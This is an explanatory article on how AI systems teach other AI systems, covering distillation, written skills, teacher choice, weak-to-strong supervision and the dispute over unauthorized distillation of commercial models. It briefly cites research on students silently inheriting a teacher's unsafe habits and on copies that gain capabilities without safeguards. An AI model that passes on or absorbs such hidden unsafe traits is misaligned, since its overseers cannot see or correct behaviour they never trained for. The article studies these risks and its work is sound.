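# How AI systems teach other AI systems: methods, tests and inherited faults

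## What it means for one AI system to teach another

One AI system teaches another when developers use the first system's answers, corrections or written advice to make the second one better at something. The first system is the teacher and the second is the student. *Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which the student, a cheap model called DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to find every inventory item whose stock had fallen below a threshold and restock it. The student had software tools to list items, query stock and restock, and it could take at most ten actions. In one run, an attempt reached that limit before the restocking was complete. The teacher, Anthropic's costlier Claude-Sonnet-5, then wrote a short procedure that said to get all the stock levels in one go and then make only the necessary updates. The student received this text along with its later inventory tasks.

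Over four such runs, the untaught student succeeded in 68 of 96 inventory attempts (70.8%) and the taught student in 83 (86.5%). But a longer experiment with the same two models, on tasks generated at a hard setting, found no inventory gain, with success rates of 56.7% for the untaught student and 55.0% for the taught one. A better way of reading the stock doesn't reduce the number of restock calls, because each low item still needs its own. So it takes some care to determine what a student learned from its teacher, whether it would have learned the same thing alone, and what else it picked up in the process.

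### What training changes and what a task leaves behind

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. The weights change during training but not during ordinary use. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Each example adjusts the weights slightly so that its text becomes more probable.

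Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so developers often use low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, and the rank $r$ is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank of 32 therefore needs about 262,000 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) used rank 32 for the teacher and rank 64 for the student in one setting, and each of its experiments ran on a single graphics processor in at most six hours.

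Reinforcement learning from a verifier trains a model on its own attempts instead of examples, with no teacher involved. A verifier is a program that checks whether a task came out right, for instance by comparing the final stock levels with the thresholds. The model tries the task many times, the verifier marks each attempt pass or fail, and training makes the moves in passing attempts more likely. But a pass or fail gives very little information about a long attempt, and a model that never passes has nothing to learn from.

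An agent is a model that acts in several steps through tools, such as a shell or a database. The software around the model is its harness. Liu and Wu's harness prompts the student for a plan, allows it up to ten turns with the tools, cuts every tool result to 400 characters and shows it only the six latest messages. A model capable of restocking an inventory can still fail in this harness because it no longer sees the stock level it read earlier. Liu and Wu therefore treat the model and its harness together as the learner. The record of one attempt is a trajectory, which *Skill Transfer* (2026) defines as a sequence of thoughts, tool calls and observations.

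A written skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format in which a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and description. It reads the whole file when a skill looks relevant, and opens further files or runs bundled scripts if it needs them. The skills in the inventory experiment were simpler. Each was at most 900 characters of advice, which the student could ignore.

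An agent normally retains nothing from a task. Retraining is expensive and complicated, so developers deploy most agents with frozen weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes the result as an agent that cannot learn from its own deployment experience. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Flash finds the single stock query by luck on Monday. On Tuesday it starts again with the same weights and an empty context, so the discovery is lost unless somebody trained the model on Monday's trajectory or the harness saved a note about it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents with frozen weights can learn from feedback they get while working if it accumulates in a store outside the model, and that these stores were useful to other models too.

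### Three routes from teacher to student

A lesson has to leave its mark somewhere, either in the student's weights or in text that the student will read later.

The most direct route is plain distillation, which trains the student on the teacher's outputs. In the inventory case, the teacher would do many restocking jobs, and the developer would fine-tune the student on the trajectories that pass the verifier, making the student more likely to act in the same way. This can require little data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. However, the method depends on a better model already existing. The student may also learn more than the intended skill. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* concerns students that acquire a teacher's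 unsafe habits.

A student trained like this has seen only the situations that its teacher gets into. A good teacher never uses seven actions on single queries, so its trajectories don't show what to do with three actions left. The second route fills this gap by correcting the student's own attempts. The teacher scores each step or supplies the step it would have taken, and training adjusts the student's weights accordingly. When the teacher scores every step, the method is called on-policy distillation. These scores show where an attempt went wrong, unlike a verifier's single pass or fail, but the teacher has to be available throughout training.

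The third route leaves the weights unchanged and gives the student written material, such as a prompt, a note or a skill. People can read, edit or discard this material, and it works on models whose weights the user can't access. But it works only if the student can follow instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest student Liu and Wu tried, stayed at 11.7% with every kind of lesson.

In practice, systems combine these routes. Liu and Wu's teacher studied the student's failed attempts, as in the second route, and then wrote text, as in the third. In *Socratic Skill Learning* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the teacher comments while the student practises, and the student writes its own skill. For most purposes, the important difference between routes is where the lesson is stored, because that determines who can inspect it and what happens when someone removes it.

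### A definition from animal behaviour

Biologists have had to define teaching in animals that cannot report their intentions, and their definition is useful for AI systems too. Many psychologists count behaviour as teaching only if one individual intends to help another learn. *The cultural evolution of teaching* calls this the mentalistic definition and contrasts it with a functional one, which is based only on the behaviour's effects.

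*Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?* (Caro and Hauser, 1992) gives the functional definition of teaching. An animal teaches when it meets three conditions. It changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive observer. The change puts it at a disadvantage, or at least brings it no immediate benefit. As a result, the observer gains knowledge or a skill earlier, faster or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would never have learned. The teacher does not have to follow the pupil's progress or know what is in the pupil's mind.

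Meerkats teach without such an idea. *Lessons from animal teaching* (Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues, 2008) describes how adults first bring pups dead or disabled prey, often removing the sting from scorpions, and bring more intact prey as the pups grow. The adults choose prey mostly by the sound of the pups' begging calls. When researchers played the calls of older pups to groups with young ones, the adults brought live prey that the pups could not yet handle. The behaviour still counts as teaching by Caro and Hauser's definition, because pups given extra practice on live, stingless scorpions later outperformed siblings given dead ones. Biologists still widely use this definition, although critics have called it overly restrictive. *Teaching can teach us a lot* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2012) replies to those critics.

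The condition that the learner must gain applies unchanged to software. Testing it requires comparing the learner with how it would have done without the teacher, which is far easier with a model than with a meerkat because a model can be copied.

The condition about changed behaviour applies only partly to AI systems. Claude-Sonnet-5 meets it by writing a restocking procedure specifically for a student. But a developer can also distill from answers that a model wrote for ordinary users, with no student in mind. In an animal, Hoppitt and colleagues would call this "inadvertent social information", and it would not count as teaching. Machine-learning researchers use the word "teacher" in both cases. This wider usage does little harm as long as readers remember that in the second case nobody tailored the answers to a student.

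Cost needs some translation. In biology the criterion serves to screen out behaviour that evolved for another purpose, and Hoppitt and colleagues think it does this imperfectly: feeding the young is costly and passes on food preferences, yet it may have evolved simply because it feeds them. A developer who sets up a software teacher knows what it is for, so that screening has no work left to do. What remains is the bill. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) gives the teacher a finite budget of advice, and *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023) scores it by the learner's reward minus the cost of the demonstration. Liu and Wu ask when teaching becomes cheaper than simply using a stronger model for every task. With a one-off preparation cost, and costs per task for the stronger model, for choosing a skill and for running the student,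 teaching pays once the number of later tasks $N$ satisfies

$$N > \frac{C_{\text{prepare}}}{C_{\text{strong}} - C_{\text{select}} - C_{\text{execute}}}$$

provided that the denominator is positive and the student is accurate enough. In three of their main runs the teacher and student together cost $0.67 per run on average, testing included. If the stronger model cost two cents more per task than the taught student, an outlay of that size would come back after 34 tasks.

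### Five comparisons for a claimed gain

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that one can evaluate a teacher only after the student has learned. The evidence about a teacher is therefore the student's score, and how one interprets that score depends on what one compares it with. The invented figures below describe a student that completes 60% of its tasks before teaching and 72% afterwards.

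| Comparison | Taught student | Control | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an untaught student | 72% | 60% | +12 |
| With a student that practised alone on the same budget | 72% | 67% | +5 |
| With a student that received a generic lesson | 72% | 65% | +7 |
| With the teacher removed (control: practised alone) | 70% | 67% | +3 |
| On new tasks, teacher removed (control: practised alone) | 58% | 57% | +1 |

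The last two rows keep the student that practised alone as the control because it was the strongest rival. All five differences accurately describe the same lesson, so a developer could report only the top row without saying anything false.

Comparing the taught student with an untaught one gives the raw gain, but even this comparison needs repeated runs. In one control experiment, Liu and Wu's students ended four runs with the same six generic skills, yet their final scores ranged from 71.7% to 82.5%. A 12-point gain in a single run would be only slightly larger than that spread. The main result is more reliable because the taught student beat the untaught one in all four runs, by an average of 11.5 points across five kinds of task.

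The most demanding control is a student that learns from practice alone, since a student that fails, reflects on the failure and writes itself a note may make most of the improvement without a teacher. Liu and Wu tried this on a smaller scale. Their student's score rose from 72.2% to 81.9% with skills it had written for itself, and to 83.3% with skills from Claude-Sonnet-5. The teacher's skills therefore added 11.1 points to the starting score, but only 1.4 points more than the student's own skills did, a difference of one successful attempt in 72. This was a single run, which Liu and Wu call exploratory, so it does not prove the teacher useless, but it does mean that any claim for the teacher needs evidence that it beats practice alone. Both versions of the student had the same tasks to learn from. A strict test would also give them the same budget, because a call to the teacher costs more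 than a call to the student.

Giving the student a generic lesson tests whether any sensible advice would have worked as well. Six generic skills, such as doing the stages of a job in order, left the student at averages of 75.0% and 79.2% in the two halves of that control experiment, about where it was untaught. In a stricter comparison, Claude-Sonnet-5 itself wrote lessons from failed attempts but without a profile of this student. Those lessons brought the student to 81.0%, compared with 86.5% with the profile, so a little under half of the 11.5-point gain depended on studying the student.

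One way to tell whether a student has learned or was only being helped is to test it without the teacher. *Teaching to Learn* (2020) distinguishes between helping a learner make the right choice now, making it able to choose well without help, and making it able to do so on similar tasks. It warns that a teacher can achieve the first by manipulation. If the teaching retrained the student's weights, the test only requires running the student without calling the teacher. If the teacher wrote skills for the student to use, the student still has that text after the teacher is removed. Liu and Wu froze three of their skill libraries and found average gains of 5.6 to 11.1 points without the teacher, depending on how the harness delivered the skills. Removing the text as well returns the student to its original state, because its weights did not change.

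"New tasks" usually has the weakest of its several meanings, which is unseen cases of a kind of task the student already knows. Liu and Wu test the student on new tasks from families it met during teaching, so it may get a new inventory but not a new kind of job. Zhu and colleagues carry only the written package into fresh sessions, but they also test on unseen cases from a familiar family. These are fair tests of whether the student has learned more than a memorised answer. They don't show whether a student that has learned to read all its stock levels in one query would do the same with a payroll database.

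## Choosing the teacher

Researchers have repeatedly found cases in which a better teacher produced a worse student, an effect they call the capacity gap. The strongest model available is therefore not always the best teacher, even though it solves more tasks and makes fewer mistakes. How much the gap matters depends on the kind of teaching, and experiments from 2026 have narrowed the claim.

### When a better teacher produces a worse student

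The most thorough measurements come from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one) in English web text. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, which is another name for weights, and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The score was cross-entropy, the model's average surprise at the real text, so lower is better. They found that the student's cross-entropy $L_S$ follows

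$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\,\bigl(1+r^{1/f_1}\bigr)^{-c_1 f_1}\,\bigl(A N_S^{-\alpha'}+B D_S^{-\beta'}\bigr)^{\gamma'}, \qquad r = \frac{L_T}{d_1 \widetilde{L}_S}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's cross-entropy, $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens the student trains on, and $\widetilde{L}_S$ is the cross-entropy the student would have reached by training on the text without a teacher. The ratio $r$ compares the teacher with the student trained without one. The remaining letters are constants that Busbridge and colleagues estimated from their runs.

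The first term is the cross-entropy of a student that copies its teacher perfectly. The rest is the copying error, the amount that imperfect copying adds. As the teacher improves, the first term falls but the copying error rises, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to match. Past the point where the two changes cancel, a better teacher makes the student worse. A larger student, or one trained on more text, has a lower copying error and can therefore use a better teacher. The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy, $L_T$, so a small teacher trained for longer can replace a large one with the same $L_T$.

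The formula matched the experiments to within about 1%. It also shows that, with enough text or computing power, ordinary training always catches up with distillation. A developer who would have to train a teacher for just one student gets better results by spending that computing power on the student. However, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these results concern pretraining on existing text. They don't show what happens when a finished model learns from a teacher's written reasoning.

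Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied that case in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to problems drawn from a 7,500-problem mathematics set, then averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests. They compared a teacher with 72 billion parameters (72B) with a 3B teacher. Another comparison used two 32B teachers, one that wrote long reasoning with many second thoughts and one that wrote short solutions. Five of the ten students scored as follows.

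| Student | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Long reasoning | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.9 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.7 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.5 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Only three of the ten students did better with the small teacher, and by at most 3.5 points. Reasoning length mattered more. Five students did better with short solutions, one of them by 7.1 points.

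This experiment didn't compare the students' results with their scores before teaching. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran it with that comparison in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*. In most configurations the students got worse whichever teacher they had, so Li and colleagues had largely been comparing how much each teacher lowered the students' scores. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which excluded the stronger teacher's extra correct answers.

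Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers led the students by more than 30 points on average, and compared a 14B teacher with a 72B one. Teaching reliably helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those, the smallest students still did better with the weaker teacher, which supports the capacity gap more than the paper's sceptical abstract suggests. But on the two tasks where the teachers' own scores were far apart, the stronger teacher's students were better or about as good at every size. Most of this advantage came from the stronger teacher having solved 1.3 to 1.8 times as many training problems, and its lead largely disappeared when both teachers supplied solutions to the same problems. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so the count of eight is uncertain.

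### Why a teacher's own score is a poor guide

A wider comparison shows how little a teacher's test score reveals. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, paired 11 teachers with five students. Each teacher solved 5,000 mathematics problems three times over, and each student trained separately on each set of solutions. The highest-scoring teacher, Qwen-3-30B-Thinking at 92.3%, was not the best for any of the five students. GPT-OSS-120B scored 88.3% itself but brought the smallest student to only 22.9%, while Qwen-3-8B, which scored 82.5%, brought the same student to 34.2%. Qwen-3-4B-Thinking came within one point of the best teacher for every student. (Yang and colleagues cite it as a teacher too weak for their 14B student, yet it trailed the best teacher there by just 0.6 points.)

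Four of the five students were Qwen models, so family resemblance may explain part of this, though Yang and colleagues found no simple rule based on size or family. They propose measuring the fit directly with a rank-surprisal ratio, which needs no training of the student:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \text{rank}(t_k)}{\sum_k -\log p(t_k)}$$

For each token $t_k$ of a teacher's solution, $p(t_k)$ is the probability the student gives it, and the rank is its place in the student's list of candidates, 1 being the most likely. A low ratio of rank to surprisal, $-\log p(t_k)$, marks text that the student would seldom write but still places among its likelier options, so the text is new to the student but within its reach. The ratio tracked the students' later scores with an average rank correlation of 0.86. A developer can therefore compare candidate teachers using a small sample of solutions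 from each.

A teacher that corrects the student's own attempts, instead of supplying solutions to copy, can still give corrections that are unfamiliar to the student. In *SOD* (2026), which trained small agents by on-policy distillation, a 0.6B student's average accuracy fell when a 14B teacher replaced a 4B one. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the highest-scoring of four teachers was the least effective for a 1.7B student, because the scores it gave individual tokens did not separate the student's correct attempts from the incorrect ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two teachers of the same student and found that the one with lower test scores taught better. That teacher's likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start, and the student trained by the other teacher never caught up.

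Some methods keep a strong teacher but reduce its mismatch with the student. *MiCoTA* (2025) adds an assistant model about half the teacher's size. The assistant learns from the teacher, then writes solutions about half as long as the teacher's for the student to learn from. In *TeacherGRPO*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a weaker assistant lowers the quality of the teaching, and they adapt the teacher to the student instead. Simply training the teacher to imitate the student destroyed the teacher's ability to reason, so the adaptation needs care.

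### A weaker teacher with a stronger student

Sometimes the only available teacher is weaker than the student. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem: people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct answers to find its ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the taught student covers:

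$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{taught student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60, the taught student scores 72 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is $(72-60)/(80-60) = 0.6$, or 60%. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of zero.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. Burns and colleagues suggest this happens because the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and even flawed labels can bring it out. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when an added training term rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions. Students recovered almost none of the gap on chess puzzles with the smallest teachers, and usually about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot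 replies people would prefer.

The PGR doesn't account for how well the student would score without a teacher. Suppose the student in the worked example had scored 70 after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The teacher would then have added only two points, but the PGR would still be 60%. This is a realistic worry because Burns and colleagues found that, on many tasks, their largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers.

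The researchers found that none of their methods worked in every setting. Their students had read human-level work during pretraining, which may have made such knowledge unusually easy to bring out. A future model might also find a human supervisor's errors easier to imitate than today's students find a small model's. Even in these experiments, when the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), likewise attributes the limits of this kind of training to the weak teacher's quality and the training objective, and warns against training the strong model for too long.

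In the most systematic later test, *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5B to 14B, as mathematics experts. They then used on-policy distillation to teach untrained models of all five sizes from each expert. Every student larger than its teacher finished above the teacher's best score. The 14B student reached 77.7% when taught by the 0.5B expert, whose own best score was about 41%, and 87.3% when taught by the 14B expert. With 87.3% as the ceiling, the PGR is roughly 80%. Every student also improved on its own starting point, which is more telling because a 14B model may well start above a 0.5B expert.

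A larger teacher helped only up to about the student's own size. The 0.5B student's best score was 40.8% with a 3B teacher and 37.7% with the 14B one. Bao and colleagues also estimate that, of two teachers with equal scores, the smaller one teaches better. That estimate depends on a few extra runs whose teachers were distilled students, so it may partly reflect how those teachers were trained.

In the same runs, Bao and colleagues tested bootstrapping, in which a weak model teaches a slightly stronger one, which then teaches a stronger one still. Burns and colleagues had found that this helped with chess but did little for language tasks and nothing for predicting preferences. Bao and colleagues found that every chain did worse than direct teaching by the smallest expert, even though the intermediate teachers scored higher than that expert.

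### Peers, groups and copies of the student

A peer, or teacher of about the student's own size, does well in these comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' study, the best teacher for the untrained Qwen-3-4B was the reasoning model of the same family and size, which brought it to 61.9%, compared with 55.8% for the 671B DeepSeek-R1. But the peer has to become an expert first. When Bao and colleagues' experts taught untrained copies of their own starting model, the students came within half a point of what reinforcement learning alone had achieved. So there is little reason to train such a peer for a single student. A shared base model also makes it easier for unrelated traits to pass between teacher and student.

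Several specialist teachers could each cover the field they are strongest in, and disagreement between them could expose errors. The evidence for using many teachers is thin, however. *AgentArk* (2026) distilled the joint work of groups of 5, 10 and 20 agents, but all the agents ran the same 32B model, so it tested group size and not specialization. An 8B student gained modestly from larger groups, while a 0.6B student gained nothing beyond five agents and sometimes got worse. Li and colleagues had more success mixing solutions from two teachers. Their 3B student scored 45.8 when a fifth of its training solutions came from a 72B teacher and the rest from a 3B teacher, about six points more than with either teacher alone.

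The student can also learn from a copy of itself. In on-policy self-distillation, the copy is shown a correct solution or feedback on an attempt, and its scores then train the student to do without that help. This needs few resources and avoids any difference in family or size between teacher and student. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) found that the student's final gain was proportional to the initial gap between the student and the helped copy. Across model sizes, this relationship rests on only four data points, but it suggests first checking whether the extra information improves the copy, since otherwise the student has nothing to learn from it. The method can also damage reasoning, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the damage occurs at the points where the student is least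 certain what to write next.

### Permission to learn from another company's model

A suitable teacher may be off limits because a provider's terms of use can forbid customers from training other models on its outputs, even if they pay for every answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, counts distillation as authorized in its *Issue Brief* (2026) if it happens within one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. It uses the term adversarial distillation for attempts to replicate a model's capabilities from its outputs, often through covert access and in breach of the developer's terms. This raises safety concerns as well as property ones, because the copy may acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards. A university group that openly trains a small student on a closed model's answers fits neither category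 well, since it may breach the terms without doing anything covert.

On the day the brief appeared, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's capabilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, since it doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The alleged DeepSeek traffic included requests to grade answers against a rubric, so Claude would have been teaching by scoring attempts as well as by supplying text. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions, based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other companies, but its post doesn't include the underlying records.

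OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September the NSA, CISA and the FBI widened the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Its chronology has at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

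Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China has publicly rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese AI. Both news articles also mention the accusation that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission. That accusation is relevant to whether the companies are being consistent, but it doesn't settle whether anyone broke Anthropic's terms.

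Besides the legal risk, a developer risks training a student on answers that the teacher's provider has deliberately made worse. The US agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect unauthorized distillation, and Anthropic is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for distillation. Providers of closed models also tend to hide the models' full reasoning and often withhold the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs, so an open model with lower scores can be the more useful teacher.

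### Which teacher to try first

| Situation | Teacher to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One permitted candidate is far stronger at the task | The stronger one | That the student beats its own untaught score (Kajitsuka and colleagues) |
| A small student, and candidates with similar scores | The one whose solutions fit the student best | The rank-surprisal ratio on a small sample (Yang and colleagues) |
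| On-policy distillation within one model family | An expert of about the student's size | Whether a smaller expert does nearly as well (Bao and colleagues) |
| Only a weaker expert exists | That expert, directly and without a chain of intermediates | The student's untaught score, and signs that it is learning the teacher's mistakes |
| No better model, but correct solutions or feedback exist | A copy of the student that sees them | That the extra information improves the copy |
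| The best candidate is another company's closed model | That model only if its terms allow it, otherwise an open one | The current terms or licence |

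## Retraining a student on a teacher's answers and corrections

Distillation can train a student on the probabilities a teacher gives to possible answers, on text the teacher has written, or on the teacher's scores for the student's own attempts. Researchers call a model's current behavior its policy. Training on the student's own attempts is on-policy, while training on the teacher's text is off-policy because the student didn't produce the examples.

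### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their teachers were image and speech classifiers, including groups of networks that were accurate together but needed too much computation to serve many users. They pointed out that such a classifier learns to rank the wrong answers as well as to pick the right one. It rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, for example, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking one for a carrot.

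The classifier gives each possible answer $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, or softer. Here is an invented example of a teacher classifying a photograph of a BMW.

| Answer | Raw score | Correct label | Teacher at $T=1$ | Teacher at $T=5$ |
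|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 100% | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0% | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0% | 0.005% | 9.4% |

The correct label treats the truck and the carrot as equally wrong. The teacher's ordinary probabilities do separate them, but the numbers are too small to have much effect on training. At a temperature of 5 the difference is large enough to learn from. The student minimizes a weighted average of two terms:

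$$\mathcal{L} = (1-w)\,T^2\,H\bigl(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\bigr) + w\,H\bigl(y, q^{(1)}\bigr), \qquad H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$$

Here $p^{(T)}$ and $q^{(T)}$ are the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities, $q^{(1)}$ are the student's probabilities at a temperature of 1, and $y$ is the correct label. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small weight $w$ on the label. The factor $T^2$ makes up for the weaker adjustments that softened probabilities produce.

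Suppose one student has the same raw scores as the teacher, and another has the truck and carrot scores swapped. Both give the BMW 99.7%, so both have the same loss on the correct label, $H(y, q^{(1)})$, of 0.0025. But $H(p^{(5)}, q^{(5)})$ is 0.80 for the first student and 0.89 for the second, so training pushes the second student to correct its ranking.

On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The network that trained alone had none of the usual protection against overfitting, so this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of having a teacher. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after the researchers had raised its general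 tendency to answer "3" by an amount they chose using that same test set. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits. A student can therefore learn things that its examples never show, and it could pick up unwanted traits in the same way.

At every position in a text, a language model assigns probabilities to thousands of tokens rather than ten digits, so a teacher's probabilities for one page contain a great deal of information.

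### Fine-tuning on written solutions and trajectories

When a developer has only the teacher's text, the student learns to make that text more probable:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In this formula $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the teacher's solution, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the token probabilities of a student with weights $\theta$. Each token works like a correct label in the BMW example, so the student doesn't see how the teacher ranked the alternatives. The solution still shows the order of the steps, the checks, and the points at which the teacher gave up on one approach and tried another. An agent's trajectory also contains tool results, which the student must read but never write, so the sum normally leaves them out.

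A student can learn more from some correct solutions than from others. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, started with a 1.5B mathematics model that answered 62.6% of test questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions to the training problems raised its score to only 63.4%. Fine-tuning the same starting model on correct solutions from a version trained with reinforcement learning raised it to 74.2%, close to the teacher's own 74.8%. Both sets of solutions had the right answers, so the teacher must have contributed something about how to reach them. Kim and colleagues couldn't explain the difference by surface features, since the teacher's solutions were no longer than the student's and contained fewer phrases such as "let's verify".

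### Why perfect demonstrations are not enough

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much a student can lose by never seeing what to do after a mistake. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost. If the student departs from the teacher on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps along the teacher's own path, then

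$$J_{\text{student}} \le J_{\text{teacher}} + n^2\varepsilon$$

A student with an average error rate of 1% over 50 steps can lose an average of up to $50^2 \times 0.01 = 25$ more steps than its teacher, or half the task. The worst case occurs when all the error falls on the first step. The student then has a $50 \times 1\% = 50\%$ chance of going wrong immediately, and if it never recovers, it loses all 50 steps.

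If the error rate is instead $\varepsilon$ along the path that the student itself takes, the bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps:

$$J_{\text{student}} \le J_{\text{teacher}} + u\,n\,\varepsilon$$

The number $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most $1 \times 50 \times 0.01 = 0.5$.

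Both results are upper bounds, so a real student may do much better than either. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a model predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes is about 9.4, compared with the first bound's 25. A 1% error rate is also harder to achieve on the student's own path, which includes the situations its mistakes create, than on the teacher's. If a mistake can't be undone, $u$ can be as large as $n$, which raises the second bound to 25 as well.

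In Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the student acts, and the teacher then supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the student reached. The student is retrained on these answers together with all the earlier examples, and the process repeats. In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., this worked better than earlier methods. A language model probably starts out better able to recover from mistakes than their game-playing students because it has already been trained on many accounts of people correcting their own.

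### Scoring the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to every token. The teacher reads the student's attempt and computes its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Training then reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

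Here $x$ is again the task, but $y$ is now the student's own attempt, $L$ tokens long. $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written before position $t$, and $v$ runs over every token it could write next. $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{teacher}}$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks and attempts. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence at one position, which is zero when the two models agree exactly. The student makes new attempts after each round of training, so the teacher always scores situations that the student currently gets into.

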